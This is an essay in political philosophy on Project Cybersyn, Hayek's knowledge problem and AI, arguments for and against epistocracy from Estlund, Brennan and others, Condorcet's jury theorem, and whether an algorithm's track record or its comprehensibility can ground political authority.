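Chile's Project Cybersyn (1971–73) had a more modest aim than its reputation as an attempt to run an economy by computer suggests. The socialist government of Salvador Allende had taken over the main mining companies and dozens of large industrial firms, and Fernando Flores, a young official responsible for many of them, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help. *Project Cybersyn*, an excerpt from Medina's history of the episode, describes how the builders connected factories to the only mainframe computer they could use.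 They did this by telex, a system of typewriters that exchange messages over telephone lines, after finding 400 unused machines in storage.

Under the plan, state factories would send production figures every day, whereas earlier reports had used monthly or yearly data. Researchers had to study each enterprise, choose indicators to follow and set a normal range for each. The software, called Cyberstride, compared new figures with its forecasts. If a factory's output dropped, the software estimated whether this was a one-day anomaly, a lasting step down or the start of a trend. Beer wanted the warning to go first to the factory's managers, and to the ministry only if they failed to fix the problem in time.

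This required far less central knowledge than Lange's equations, since officials would look only at the factories in trouble. Beer also thought that workers should design the models of their own plants because they knew those plants best, which fits Hayek's argument that much economic knowledge is local.

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike across the country, hoping to halt the economy. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open, track the trucks it still had, and send fuel and materials where they were most needed. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina believes it helped the government survive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a notebook entry called *Project Cybersyn*, points out that this work seems to have made no use of the forecasting software or the control room, and that telegrams would have done just as well.

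Edwards (2026) tried to measure the effect in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*. The strike cut industrial output by about 9 per cent. He used monthly figures for twenty sectors to estimate how much each should have lost. The four sectors the government had prioritised did better than predicted, by 17 index points on average. This is weak evidence, because about one in ten random choices of four sectors would show a gap as large. The gains also came mainly in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, any of which could explain them. He found no measurable protection in food and drink, where the need for coordination was greatest.

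Cybersyn never set prices or decided how much steel the country should make. The team built a prototype of its control room, and had only begun work on a simulator of the whole economy when Beer returned in March 1972. Medina judged that even a finished system could not have dealt with runaway inflation, falling copper prices or black-market hoarding. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project "a masterful branding effort". The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn, so the project never tested whether a computer could plan an economy.

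### What measurement leaves out

Cybersyn's researchers had to choose what to count in each factory, as any government must when it measures something. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called a society "legible" when officials can understand it from the centre through maps, registers and standard units. He argued that states often go on to remake places to fit the records.

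His best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters measured forests by the timber they would yield and left out the fodder, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers gathered there. They then replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which was easier to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because it lived off soil that the old forest had built up. In the second generation, yields in many places fell by 20 to 30 per cent. The foresters had damaged even the timber supply, because it depended on things they weren't measuring.

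People also change their behavior when they are measured. France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which an official could count from the street, so peasants built houses with fewer of them. Many other measures have also stopped working once they became targets.

Scott recognised that vaccination campaigns and famine relief need records, so he didn't conclude that states should stop measuring. He also thought large companies simplified the world much as governments did. A modern system could have recorded fungi, insects and soil chemistry along with the timber. That would have helped, but someone in 1800 would still have had to realise that fungi were worth recording.

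### Does current AI weaken Hayek's argument?

*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information is from where people or machines process it. The information needed for a collective decision is almost always spread through the population, but the processing can happen in one place or in many. A central system therefore needs enough computing power and access to local knowledge. It also needs people to report truthfully, and they may have reasons not to.

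Computing power is probably the easiest of these to get, although it is a bigger obstacle than Lange thought. In a 2012 essay, Shalizi supposed that a computer could find the best plan for 12 million products in one second. But cement in Leeds in March isn't the same good as cement in Cornwall in June, so a useful plan might need a thousand times as many variables. With the standard methods he considered, computing time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so the larger plan would take about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years. A computer a million times faster would still need about nine hours, which is slow but usable. Planners could also settle for an approximate answer, as markets do.

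In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI is making local knowledge easier to move as well. Machine learning can digitise records, extract skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns no person had noticed. They think a shopkeeper's feel for local demand now gives little advantage over Walmart's headquarters, which can analyse detailed sales data from its stores.

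They put this into a model of a company with N branches, whose headquarters can process information about only K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of a local manager's effort by λ (lambda). The share of that value, before coordination, that a manager could achieve without headquarters is α (alpha). If the branches are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is certain to produce more whenever

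λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches and an α of 0.2, if headquarters can handle only 10 branches, the condition holds only if coordination makes each manager's effort more than 12 times as valuable. If headquarters can handle all 100, a gain of just over 20 per cent is enough. When the knowledge can't be transferred, the local managers should own the assets in the model, which is Hayek's answer.

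Planning a country's economy is very different from planning a chain of shops. Davidson argues that planning inside a company works only because markets outside it provide prices. Walmart can calculate whether to stock a brand of soup because it knows what the soup, the lorry and the shelf space cost. As Mises pointed out, a single planner for the whole economy would have no such outside prices. Simulations can easily miss this difficulty. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares different ways of planning an economy on a computer, but acknowledges that its central planner has direct access to data on production methods and capacities, so it does not address Hayek's question of how a planner would get that data.

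AI may also move knowledge away from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb observes that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains. With a good AI system, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of companies supports such large conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Some AI developers also side with Hayek. DBx (2026), on the blog Café Hayek, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as saying that collecting knowledge for a centralised intelligence "faces the same challenge" as central planning.

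Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations and in reading other people, but they expect it to shrink, because they are writing about a future AI that can do all human cognitive work. AI has already weakened the claim that tacit skills can't be transferred from the people who have them. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who popularized the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example, and cars now drive themselves. Temporary local facts are harder for a central system to obtain. However intelligent it is, it can't work out from general knowledge that leaves blocked the drain on Mill Lane this morning. A person or a sensor has to be there, and someone must have thought the drain worth watching.

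Most acts of government need much less knowledge than planning an economy. A city that lets an algorithm plan its flood walls can still buy steel at the market price. Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as arguing for decentralisation in general, which would mean that the city should still let residents correct the flood map and leave some decisions to the residents of each street. But Hayek's argument gives no strong reason to stop an algorithm from choosing where the walls go if that choice depends mainly on river levels and ground heights.

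A central system needs people to report truthfully, and better AI won't necessarily make them do so. Soviet factory managers often hid spare capacity because planners used one year's output to set the next year's target. Residents asked how badly they need a flood wall have a reason to exaggerate. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, transferable knowledge goes to whoever owns the assets, and managers can't hide it or lie about it.

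Economists have designed rules that remove this temptation in some cases. Under a rule Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, people state how much money their preferred option is worth to them, and anyone whose statement changes the result pays the amount the others lose by it. Suppose Ann would give £30,000 to have the wall at the harbour, while Ben and Cal would give £20,000 and £5,000 to have it at the hospital. The harbour wins by £30,000 to £25,000, and Ann pays £25,000. If the harbour wall were worth only £20,000 to her, she could still win by claiming £30,000, but she would pay £5,000 more than it was worth to her. The rule has serious weaknesses. Rich people can afford to state larger sums. And if Ben and Cal agree to claim £1 million each, the hospital wins and neither of them pays anything, because either claim would have been enough without the other.

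A government could use satellites, meters and cameras to rely less on what people report, though people would lose some privacy. It would still have to ask them about many things, and their answers would depend on how it might use the information. A tenant may describe the damp in her basement to an adviser who can help her apply for repairs. She has more reason to keep quiet if she would be telling a system that can declare the building unfit to live in, with no appeal.

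## Does knowing better give a right to rule?

If a few people did have the knowledge that governing requires, it would be natural to think that they should govern. Rule by those more likely to make correct political decisions is now called epistocracy, a word the philosopher David Estlund introduced in 2003. Most of its present defenders would keep elections and parliaments but give more power to citizens who know more about politics. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* connects the recent frustration with ignorant voters to the British referendum on leaving the European Union and the election of Donald Trump.

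### What makes you boss?

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims: that political questions have better and worse answers regardless of how people vote, that a relatively small number of people know these answers better than others do, and that their knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else.

Estlund opposes epistocracy, but he accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them. Anyone who thinks a majority can pass an unjust law believes in a standard that doesn't depend on votes. Nearly everyone also believes that some people are worse than others at judging what is just, which implies that some are better. There can be better judges even though people will never agree on who they are. This is also compatible with moral equality, since two people can deserve equal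 respect without having equally good judgement.

He calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients consent to what their doctors do, but most people have never consented to their government, so political experts can't claim authority in the same way.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more power over policy, argued with Estlund about this on the website Cato Unbound (2006). Caplan pointed out that a majority bosses people about just as a panel of experts would. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he added that "because I know best" seems a far better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". Estlund had conceded in *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people about and that someone can sometimes have a satisfactory answer, so he needs to explain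 what a satisfactory answer would be.

Estlund's reason is that nobody has authority over another person, or may legitimately coerce them, without a justification acceptable from every qualified point of view. This is a version of public reason, the requirement that political power be justified by reasons its subjects can understand and reasonably accept. A racist who believes his race should rule does not have a qualified point of view, so his objections don't count. But a view can be wrong and still be qualified. Suppose the pope knows what God wants. Atheists who doubt it are then mistaken, but they aren't crazy or vicious, and Estlund concludes that a government may not coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Danaher later adapted this requirement to algorithms.

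Estlund's requirement is hard to apply because he never fully lists what disqualifies a point of view. Someone who denies that water runs downhill presumably can't veto the flood plan, but someone who doubts that the chief hydrologist knows which district deserves the last wall presumably can. The requirement therefore seems harder to meet for people who claim to know the right goals than for people who claim to know how rivers behave.

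Estlund also has to explain why democracy passes his test. Given his point about coin-flipping, he can't appeal to fairness alone. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even if the jury got it wrong, but only because trials are designed to find out who is guilty and have some tendency to succeed. If juries decided at random, jailers would have little reason to obey them. Similarly, a law that overtaxes someone can still bind them, within limits, if it came out of open debate and a proper vote. Estlund calls this view epistemic proceduralism. It requires democracy to do better than chance and to be the most accurate of the procedures that all qualified points of view could accept, even if some other procedure would be more accurate.

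### Brennan's right to a competent electorate

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, also starts from juries but reaches the opposite conclusion. He describes a jury that ignores the evidence, one that reasons from bizarre conspiracy theories, and one that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that nobody should enforce these verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty. From this he draws a competence principle: it is unjust to forcibly take people's life, liberty or property, or seriously alter their prospects, because of a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people or in an incompetent or unreasonable way. The principle applies to each decision separately, so a careless conviction is unjust even if the jury took great care over all its other cases.

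Voters also make decisions with serious consequences and impose them by force, including on children, foreign residents and the people they outvote. Brennan therefore thinks citizens have a right to a competent electorate and that universal suffrage violates that right.

He denies committing the expert/boss fallacy, since he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. But if the city takes the vote away from Ben because he knows nothing about politics, Ann keeps her power over Ben while he loses his over her. Ben's ignorance explains why he shouldn't rule Ann, but it doesn't by itself explain why she may rule him.

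The jury comparison has another weakness. When a jury misbehaves, a court can order a new trial with different jurors, but no second electorate can replace an incompetent one. Somebody inside the political system therefore has to decide who is competent, and that person may want to win the next election.

Brennan's main proposal is an exam, like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. For the sake of argument, he accepts that no exam could satisfy Estlund's requirement, because reasonable people will disagree about what to put in it. For example, if a candidate seriously threatens civil liberties, a voter might not need economics to see why he should be rejected, but could still fail the exam for knowing none. Brennan answers that universal suffrage and the exam are both unjust, but the exam is less so. He compares it to the minimum voting age, which few people consider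 a terrible wrong, although it is also a crude test of competence and excludes some seventeen-year-olds who know more than many adults.

The comparison between the exam and the age limit works up to a point. But everyone who lives long enough gets past the age limit without doing anything, so over a lifetime it treats people alike. Brennan replies that nearly anyone could pass the exam with enough effort. But making that effort would be much harder for a parent with two jobs than for a retired teacher.

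Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, lists the other proposals in Brennan's 2016 book, *Against Democracy*. One is plural voting, which Mill also favoured. In another, everyone votes as now, and a council of citizens who have passed a competency test can veto laws but not make them. The most unusual is the "simulated oracle". As Kogelmann describes it, officials divide the electorate into groups by age, race, sex, education and so on. Everyone then takes a test, and those who pass vote on behalf of themselves and the members of their group who failed.

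Brennan admits that the exam could be abused. The party in power might use it to disqualify its opponents' supporters, and interest groups might fight to control the agency that runs it. He would trust Denmark more than Italy to design a good exam, but he thinks Italy has a greater need for one. He suggests trying the exam first in a single American state, such as New Hampshire.

### Can poor judges make a good decision together?

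Brennan argues that because individual voters are incompetent, the electorate is too. This inference is questionable, because a group can be much more reliable than its members. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this for a simple case in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem.

Suppose there are two flood plans, one of which is better, and each voter has a 55 per cent chance of picking it. With three voters, the chance that all of them are right is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 16.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 40.8 per cent. The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. In general, for an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of

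C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k voters who could be the ones who are right. With 101 voters at 55 per cent, the answer is about 84 per cent. A single expert who is right 80 per cent of the time would do worse than this crowd, although every member of it is only slightly better than a coin. With 1,001 voters the majority would almost never be wrong. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, gives a more extreme example: once there are more than 2,633 voters, each right only 52 per cent of the time, they do better than a despot who is right 98 per cent of the time.

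If each of the 101 voters is right only 45 per cent of the time, then by the same arithmetic the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further. This could easily happen if most people share a misconception, for example that higher flood walls always make a town safer, when they may push the water into the next district. Caplan has argued that voters make such systematic mistakes about economics.

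The theorem also assumes that voters' errors are independent. Suppose the 101 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, but they belong to five blocs of about twenty whose members all copy their leader. The city then has only five independent judgements, and the majority is right about 59 per cent of the time. Real voters watch the same television channels, follow the same parties and talk to their neighbours. Mulligan adds that each vote matters less as the electorate grows, so people have less reason to inform themselves and each may be less likely to be right. Estlund would welcome evidence that democracies decide well, but he thinks the theorem is too shaky a basis for believing that they do.

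Even if all its assumptions held, the theorem wouldn't favour democracy over rule by experts. If five independent experts were each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time, more often than that of the 101 citizens. Matching them would take roughly 250 citizens who were each right 55 per cent of the time. Like Aristotle's argument, the theorem is a good argument against relying on one wise person, but an epistocrat can accept it and still favour rule by a panel of experts.

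The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies more on differences in how people think. Her *Democratic Reason* (2013) draws on a computer model by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in which simple programs search for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points. Each program checks three fixed distances ahead, such as 1, 5 and 11 points, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three helps. Another program then starts where the first one stopped. Hong and Page compared the ten programs that did best alone with ten chosen at random, and the random team usually did slightly better. The best programs used similar steps and tended to get stuck in the same places.

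Something similar could happen in the city. Five excellent engineers from the same university might all try to improve the flood plan by making the walls higher or moving them, and get stuck when neither change helps. A resident who has spent years unblocking drains may suggest widening a culvert, and the engineers can then go back to improving the walls. Landemore argues that nobody can know in advance which way of thinking the next political problem will require, so the safest course is to include as many people as possible. A small group of the wise would leave out perspectives it later needed.

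This is a good reason to consult widely, but a weaker one for giving everybody an equal vote. The programs all agree on which of two points is higher, but residents who disagree about whether to save property or homes don't share a measure of what is better. Hong and Page's theorem also assumes that at any point short of the best, some program can find an improvement. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that the theorem has little real content. A random team from a pool of capable programs also does not represent an electorate in which many people know almost nothing about the issue. The model depends on people building on each other's suggestions, which is possible in a committee but not among millions of voters in polling booths. An epistocrat could take Landemore's advice by choosing experts with different training and letting residents speak to them. Landemore would then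 have to show that such a group still misses something that only general participation supplies.

### Would better-informed voters choose better?

Estlund thinks Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes is the hardest form of epistocracy to argue against, because few people could reasonably deny that some kind of education helps people govern. He grants that a country would be better governed if all its citizens had such an education. But he argues that this doesn't justify giving educated people more votes, because they may differ from everyone else in other ways that make their judgement worse. He calls this the demographic objection.

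Suppose education makes residents 10 percentage points more likely to judge a flood plan correctly. But most educated residents live on the hill and have never had water in their kitchens, which makes them 15 points less likely to judge it correctly. Giving educated residents extra votes would make the decision worse, even though education improved their judgment. This could happen even if they sincerely wanted what is best for the city, because they may not know what a flood is like.

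The city could try to correct the sample by giving extra votes to a group of educated people with the same mix of race, class and sex as the whole population. Estlund answers that someone could still suspect the group of containing too many racists, which would be hard to test, or of having some other damaging feature that nobody has yet identified. He doesn't think such a suspicion is crazy, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past. He doesn't have to show that it is true, because under his requirement one qualified objection defeats the proposal.

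*Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (Gibbons 2025) discusses a version of the objection, by Sean Ingham and David Wiens, that doesn't rely on this requirement. They ask why some people become well informed about politics, since it takes a lot of time and a single vote almost never changes the result. One plausible answer is that they are strong supporters of a party and follow politics as fans follow a team. There is evidence that the best-informed citizens tend to be very partisan, and that partisans process political information in a more biased way. An exam would then select for bias as well as knowledge. Ingham and Wiens conclude that unless such effects are ruled out, there is no reason to expect informed voters to decide better, though they don't conclude that these voters would decide worse.

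Gibbons replies that the same reasoning applies to democracy. The people whom an exam would exclude have biases of their own, so giving them more power might also make decisions worse. By this reasoning, a country with a successful independent central bank has no grounds for expecting better results from letting voters set interest rates by referendum. Gibbons's argument seems correct, but it doesn't restore the case for epistocracy. Both sides still need evidence about particular institutions, and most countries have not tried such an exam.

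Brennan answers the objection in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018). Some object that unequal representation is unfair in itself, and he replies that a concern for fairness doesn't lead to equal votes for everyone. Others fear that epistocracy would harm people who are already disadvantaged. He thinks this fear depends on questionable factual assumptions, and that some forms of epistocracy avoid the problem.

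The simulated oracle is presumably meant to be one of them. Suppose a district has 60 tenants and 40 homeowners, and 12 tenants and 32 owners pass the test. With an ordinary exam, owners would have 32 of the 44 votes. Under the oracle, each tenant who passes casts five votes and each owner who passes casts one and a quarter, so the tenants get their 60 votes back. This is an improvement, but it works only if the 12 tenants want roughly what the other 48 would want if they were better informed. Tenants who pass a test on economics may be richer than the rest or planning to buy a house.

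### Finding competent people

Kogelmann argues that even if honest and expert officials ran the exam, they couldn't identify the right voters. Brennan's own examples include juries and electorates that act out of prejudice or take bribes. A voter can know a great deal of economics and still vote for racial segregation. So a competent voter must have moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it, as well as good reasoning, knowledge of current events and some social science. An exam can test most of these reasonably well, but not motivation, because everyone will say yes when asked whether they try to act justly.

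If officials used a sign of good motives, such as volunteering, to decide who gets the vote, people who want political power would volunteer too, and volunteering would stop showing that someone is public-spirited. Kogelmann argues that some people would give up several hours a month for a vote, even though it is very unlikely to change anything, because people who vote already aren't doing it to change the result. Many vote to express support for their side, and sports fans spend far more time and money than that on supporting a team.

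Brennan has argued that officials needn't test motives, since studies show that most people vote for what they believe is good for the country. Kogelmann found that many of the studies Brennan cites concern opinions or perceptions and don't examine voting. Others do show that selfishness explains little, but party loyalty or racial prejudice often explains people's choices instead, and these motives are no better.

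Epistocracy could improve on universal suffrage without being perfect, but Kogelmann argues that having fewer sources of bad decisions does not guarantee an improvement. A car with two potentially fatal faults is more dangerous than one with five if its two faults occur more often than the other's five put together. Likewise, an exam that removed only ignorant and irrational voters could make another source of bad decisions more common. If those who pass come mainly from one privileged group, they may vote for policies that benefit themselves, and politicians will have no need to court anyone else. Turnout already differs between groups. In the 2020 American election, 70.9 per cent of eligible white voters cast a ballot, compared with 58.4 per cent of eligible non-white voters. But politicians know that people who stayed at home could vote next time, a threat that people who fail an exam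 can't make.

Kogelmann admits that nobody knows which system would produce more injustice. That seems right, since democracies don't try to find voters with good motives either. He has shown that an exam can't deliver a fully competent electorate, which weakens Brennan's claim that citizens have a right to one. The problem he raises also arises because people can hide their motives. The philosopher Sean Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI.

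It may also be possible to get competent rulers without sorting voters. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a representative democracy that works well already produces epistocratic rule, and avoids both the demographic objection and disagreement about who is competent. Citizens have equal votes and use them to choose people to decide for them. Elections don't always pick competent people. But a legislator who has far more power than other citizens can answer Estlund's question better than someone who has only passed an exam, because the voters chose her and can remove her.

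### A test that every government might fail

Mulligan replies that Estlund's standard would rule out democracy too. He proposes what he calls a viability constraint, under which an objection to one form of government can't be sound if it would make every plausible form unjustifiable. Anarchists will reject the constraint, since they think no government is legitimate, but Estlund isn't an anarchist.

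Mulligan then makes a demographic objection to democracy. Even if large electorates gain something from their numbers, as Condorcet's theorem suggests, a reasonable person could believe that voters' biases cancel the gain. Caplan's research suggests that voters underestimate the benefits of markets, of trade and other dealings with foreigners, and of saving labour, and that they are too pessimistic about the economy. Other studies found that racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. This is far more evidence than Estlund offers against educated voters. Mulligan argues that if an unproven suspicion is enough to defeat Mill's plan, a suspicion backed by evidence must be enough to defeat democracy.

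Estlund anticipated something like this and argues that democracy doesn't have to meet the same burden, because unequal voting adds a kind of rule that equal voting lacks. Under majority rule, people who lose one vote may win the next, but a law that gives some citizens fewer votes or none permanently puts them under others. Anyone who proposes this extra subordination has to justify it, and if they can't, it shouldn't be imposed.

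Mulligan doesn't accept that democracy is the default. Americans already live under the rules of federal agencies whose officials they didn't elect and can influence only indirectly. And if coercion needs justifying, the natural default is no government at all, since a democratic majority can vote to control people's speech, religion and sex lives. Brennan would add that his exam needn't subordinate anyone permanently, because people who fail can study and try again.

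Mulligan is most persuasive about evidence. An objection should need some evidence before it can block a political system, and Estlund only suspects features that nobody has identified. Under this stricter standard, the demographic objection would depend on an exam's actual results. But Mulligan's argument doesn't remove the difference between equal and unequal votes. Federal officials hold their power through a job, under laws that elected representatives can change, and they have one vote each like everyone else. Citizens who failed Brennan's exam would be subject to laws that only other citizens could help to change.

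Estlund's later paper *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) examines this difference without relying on what qualified people could accept. In a democracy, he observes, each citizen is subject to the power of all the others, but this power is symmetrical in that nobody has a legal power over another person that the other doesn't also have over them. If people have a right to this symmetry, Estlund thinks that right may have limits, as the right to run one's own life does. Parents may overrule a small child because the child would make serious mistakes and they would prevent many of them, but nobody may take over the life of a reasonably competent adult just because they would run it better.

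By this analogy, epistocrats would have to show not only that they know better, but also that ordinary voters fall below some minimum level of competence and that rule by epistocrats would avoid grave errors. A panel of hydrologists would have no right to exclude voters if it only chose slightly better flood walls than they did, but it might have a case if it prevented one disaster after another. Estlund says that defenders of democracy can't simply dismiss such a case.

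## Is a good record enough, or must the governed understand the reasons?

A panel of hydrologists that had prevented repeated disasters would be asking the city to trust its results, but Estlund's version of public reason demands reasons that people can understand and reasonably accept. Machine learning can supply good results without such reasons, because it sometimes produces a system that forecasts very well in ways nobody can follow. The city may treat that system's decisions as binding if a good record is enough, but not if the governed must understand the reasons, however accurate the forecasts are.

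### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006) defends the best-known theory on which good results can be enough to justify authority. He asks what could justify submitting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

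A directive binds someone only if it meets two conditions. The normal justification thesis requires that the person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to work out and follow those reasons directly. The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself.

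When the river rises, for example, Ben can judge from his window whether to leave or follow the city's evacuation orders. If he would make the right choice more often by obeying, the orders meet the normal justification thesis. They also meet the independence condition, because getting his family out alive matters more than making up his own mind. An algorithm that was good at choosing spouses would presumably fail the independence condition, since most people have reason to make that choice themselves, even if they choose badly.

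Raz holds that a binding order replaces Ben's own assessment, so Ben shouldn't treat it as one more thing to weigh. There is a good argument for this, though it sounds servile. Suppose the orders are right 80 per cent of the time and Ben is right 60 per cent of the time. If he obeys only when he agrees, he does exactly what he would have done without the orders and is right only 60 per cent of the time.

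Neither condition requires Ben to know how the city makes its forecasts. He can still refuse an order that is obviously wrong, such as one to evacuate into the river. Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. If a long column of whole numbers has a fractional total, anyone can see the mistake, but a total that is off by thousands may look right until someone adds up the column again. People governed by an opaque system could catch clear mistakes, but they would have to trust it not to make great ones that aren't obvious.

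The service conception assigns authority separately for each person and subject, so it gives a machine less power than it may seem to. A forecasting system might have authority over Ben about when to leave his house, but none over a hydrologist who forecasts better, and none over anybody about schools or taxes. A machine that governed a whole country would have to meet both conditions in every field where it gave orders.

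Raz acknowledges that many people find the theory implausible and that it relies on very few ideas. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that someone who would save more for retirement by obeying a financial expert still doesn't owe the expert obedience. In some cases, Raz could answer that people should run their own finances even if they do it worse. But not everyone values making those decisions, and it would be odd if the expert gained a right to command the people who don't.

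Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's service conception can't account for the authority of democratic decisions, because it doesn't explain why they should be sounder than other decisions or why people have a moral reason to comply with them that is independent of their results. If the service conception were a complete account of authority, an elected council would have no claim against a machine with a better record. Anyone who thinks that losing a fair vote is itself a reason to accept the result will find the theory incomplete. It is more convincing about evacuations, where almost everyone wants the same thing, than about the last flood wall, where the residents of two districts want different things.

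### How long a record would need to be

Raz also says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they could follow the right one only by luck. If they can't understand a system's reasoning, most of their evidence of its legitimacy has to come from its results.

Suppose the city must repeatedly choose between two plans. A coin toss would pick the better plan 50 per cent of the time, and the system picks it 60 per cent of the time. The city wants to know how many decisions it must watch to tell the system from the coin. By the usual statistical standards, a test should have at most a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that isn't there, and at least an 80 per cent chance of finding one that is.

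Over n decisions, the coin's share of successes varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The system's share varies around 60 per cent with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4)/√n, or 0.49/√n. To keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, the city must set the pass mark 1.96 standard deviations above the coin's average. To give the system an 80 per cent chance of passing, the mark must be 0.84 standard deviations below the system's average. Both are true when

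0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.6 − 0.84 × 0.49/√n.

This gives √n = (0.98 + 0.412)/0.1 = 13.92, so the city needs about 194 decisions. The system passes if it gets about 57 per cent of them right. A city that sited four flood walls a year would need almost 50 years to make that many decisions.

If the system were much better, and right 90 per cent of the time, about a dozen decisions would be enough to show it. But if the city wanted to compare a system that was right 60 per cent of the time with a human council that was right 50 per cent of the time, and had to estimate the council's rate from a separate set of decisions, it would need about 390 decisions from each.

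These figures favor the system, because they assume that the decisions are comparable and that someone can tell afterwards which plan was better. A country may reform its pensions once in a generation, and nobody observes what would have happened under the reform it rejected. Economists can estimate it, but they often disagree. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so a long enough record would probably belong to a system no longer in use.

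A good average can also hide a small risk of disaster. A system with a 1.5 per cent risk of catastrophe per decision would still have about a one in twenty chance of making 194 decisions without one.

Routine decisions are much easier to assess. A tax office can audit thousands of returns a year and count how many people owed money. It still has to audit some returns at random, or it will never learn about the evaders its system misses. Risk scores like those from COMPAS are harder for courts to check, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released.

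A good record is therefore reasonable evidence for trusting a system with repeated forecasts, but very weak evidence for trusting it with a country's largest choices. It is no evidence about whether the city should protect property or homes, because the city must decide this before it can count the system's successes.

### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher thinks even an excellent record would not be enough. He distinguishes two complaints about government by algorithm. The first is that systems are hidden, meaning that they collect and use people's data covertly and without consent. This is mainly a privacy complaint. The second is that they are opaque, meaning that people cannot understand the reasons for their decisions. A tax office could tell everyone what data it holds and get their consent, yet still be unable to explain why its model picked a particular shopkeeper for an audit.

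His argument about opacity has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces people's opportunities to do either.
3. Therefore, relying on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise adapts Estlund's requirement. Danaher considers whether a rough description might satisfy it, such as that the tax model finds the people most likely to be evading tax. He thinks it would not, because respecting people as moral equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors the model uses, though they needn't understand every detail.

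He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. People have traditionally stored similar goods together, so a worker could figure out where to find a book. Amazon's system gives each item a barcode and puts it wherever there is room, which leaves unrelated products side by side. This uses space well, and the workers know that's why it's done, but they can't find anything unless an algorithm plans their route. Danaher fears that systems for making public decisions could start out easy to follow and gradually become just as hard to understand.

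He identifies three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, because companies protect their trade secrets and government agencies don't want people to game their systems. The second is machine learning, because even a system's programmers often can't tell exactly why it produced a given result. The third is accumulation, because programmers add new algorithms to older ones that other teams wrote, and the result depends on how they all interact. Someone might in principle take the combined system apart and understand it, but that would take an enormous amount of time.

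The second premise is too general. A published formula for siting flood walls is easier to understand than an official's hunch, so replacing the official with the formula makes the decision less opaque. Predictive models can be easy to understand too. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that a simple model is often about as accurate as a complicated one when the data consist of meaningful facts about each case. One of her examples, which is about as accurate as COMPAS, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can apply this rule, or object that it is unfair to count a defendant's age or sex. Where such rules work, a government that uses an opaque model does so by choice. Rudin's argument is less useful for language models, because nobody knows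 how to replace them with a short list of rules.

The first premise is also demanding, since few citizens could explain how their central bank sets interest rates or how their tax code works. Danaher replies that relying on experts is a compromise that society should improve on if it can. This reply is fair, but it makes comprehension a matter of degree. On his own mixed view of legitimacy, a large improvement in results might then justify some loss of understanding.

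Danaher doesn't think governments should simply refuse to use these systems. Tax offices are short of staff, and algorithms can find connections in financial records that people miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudices. He suspects that some members of the majority prefer human profiling because it favours them. Danaher is more cautious because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful programmers could reduce these biases.

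### Four ways to keep people involved

If governments keep using the algorithms, they need another way to preserve participation and understanding. Danaher considers four and doubts that any would be enough alone.

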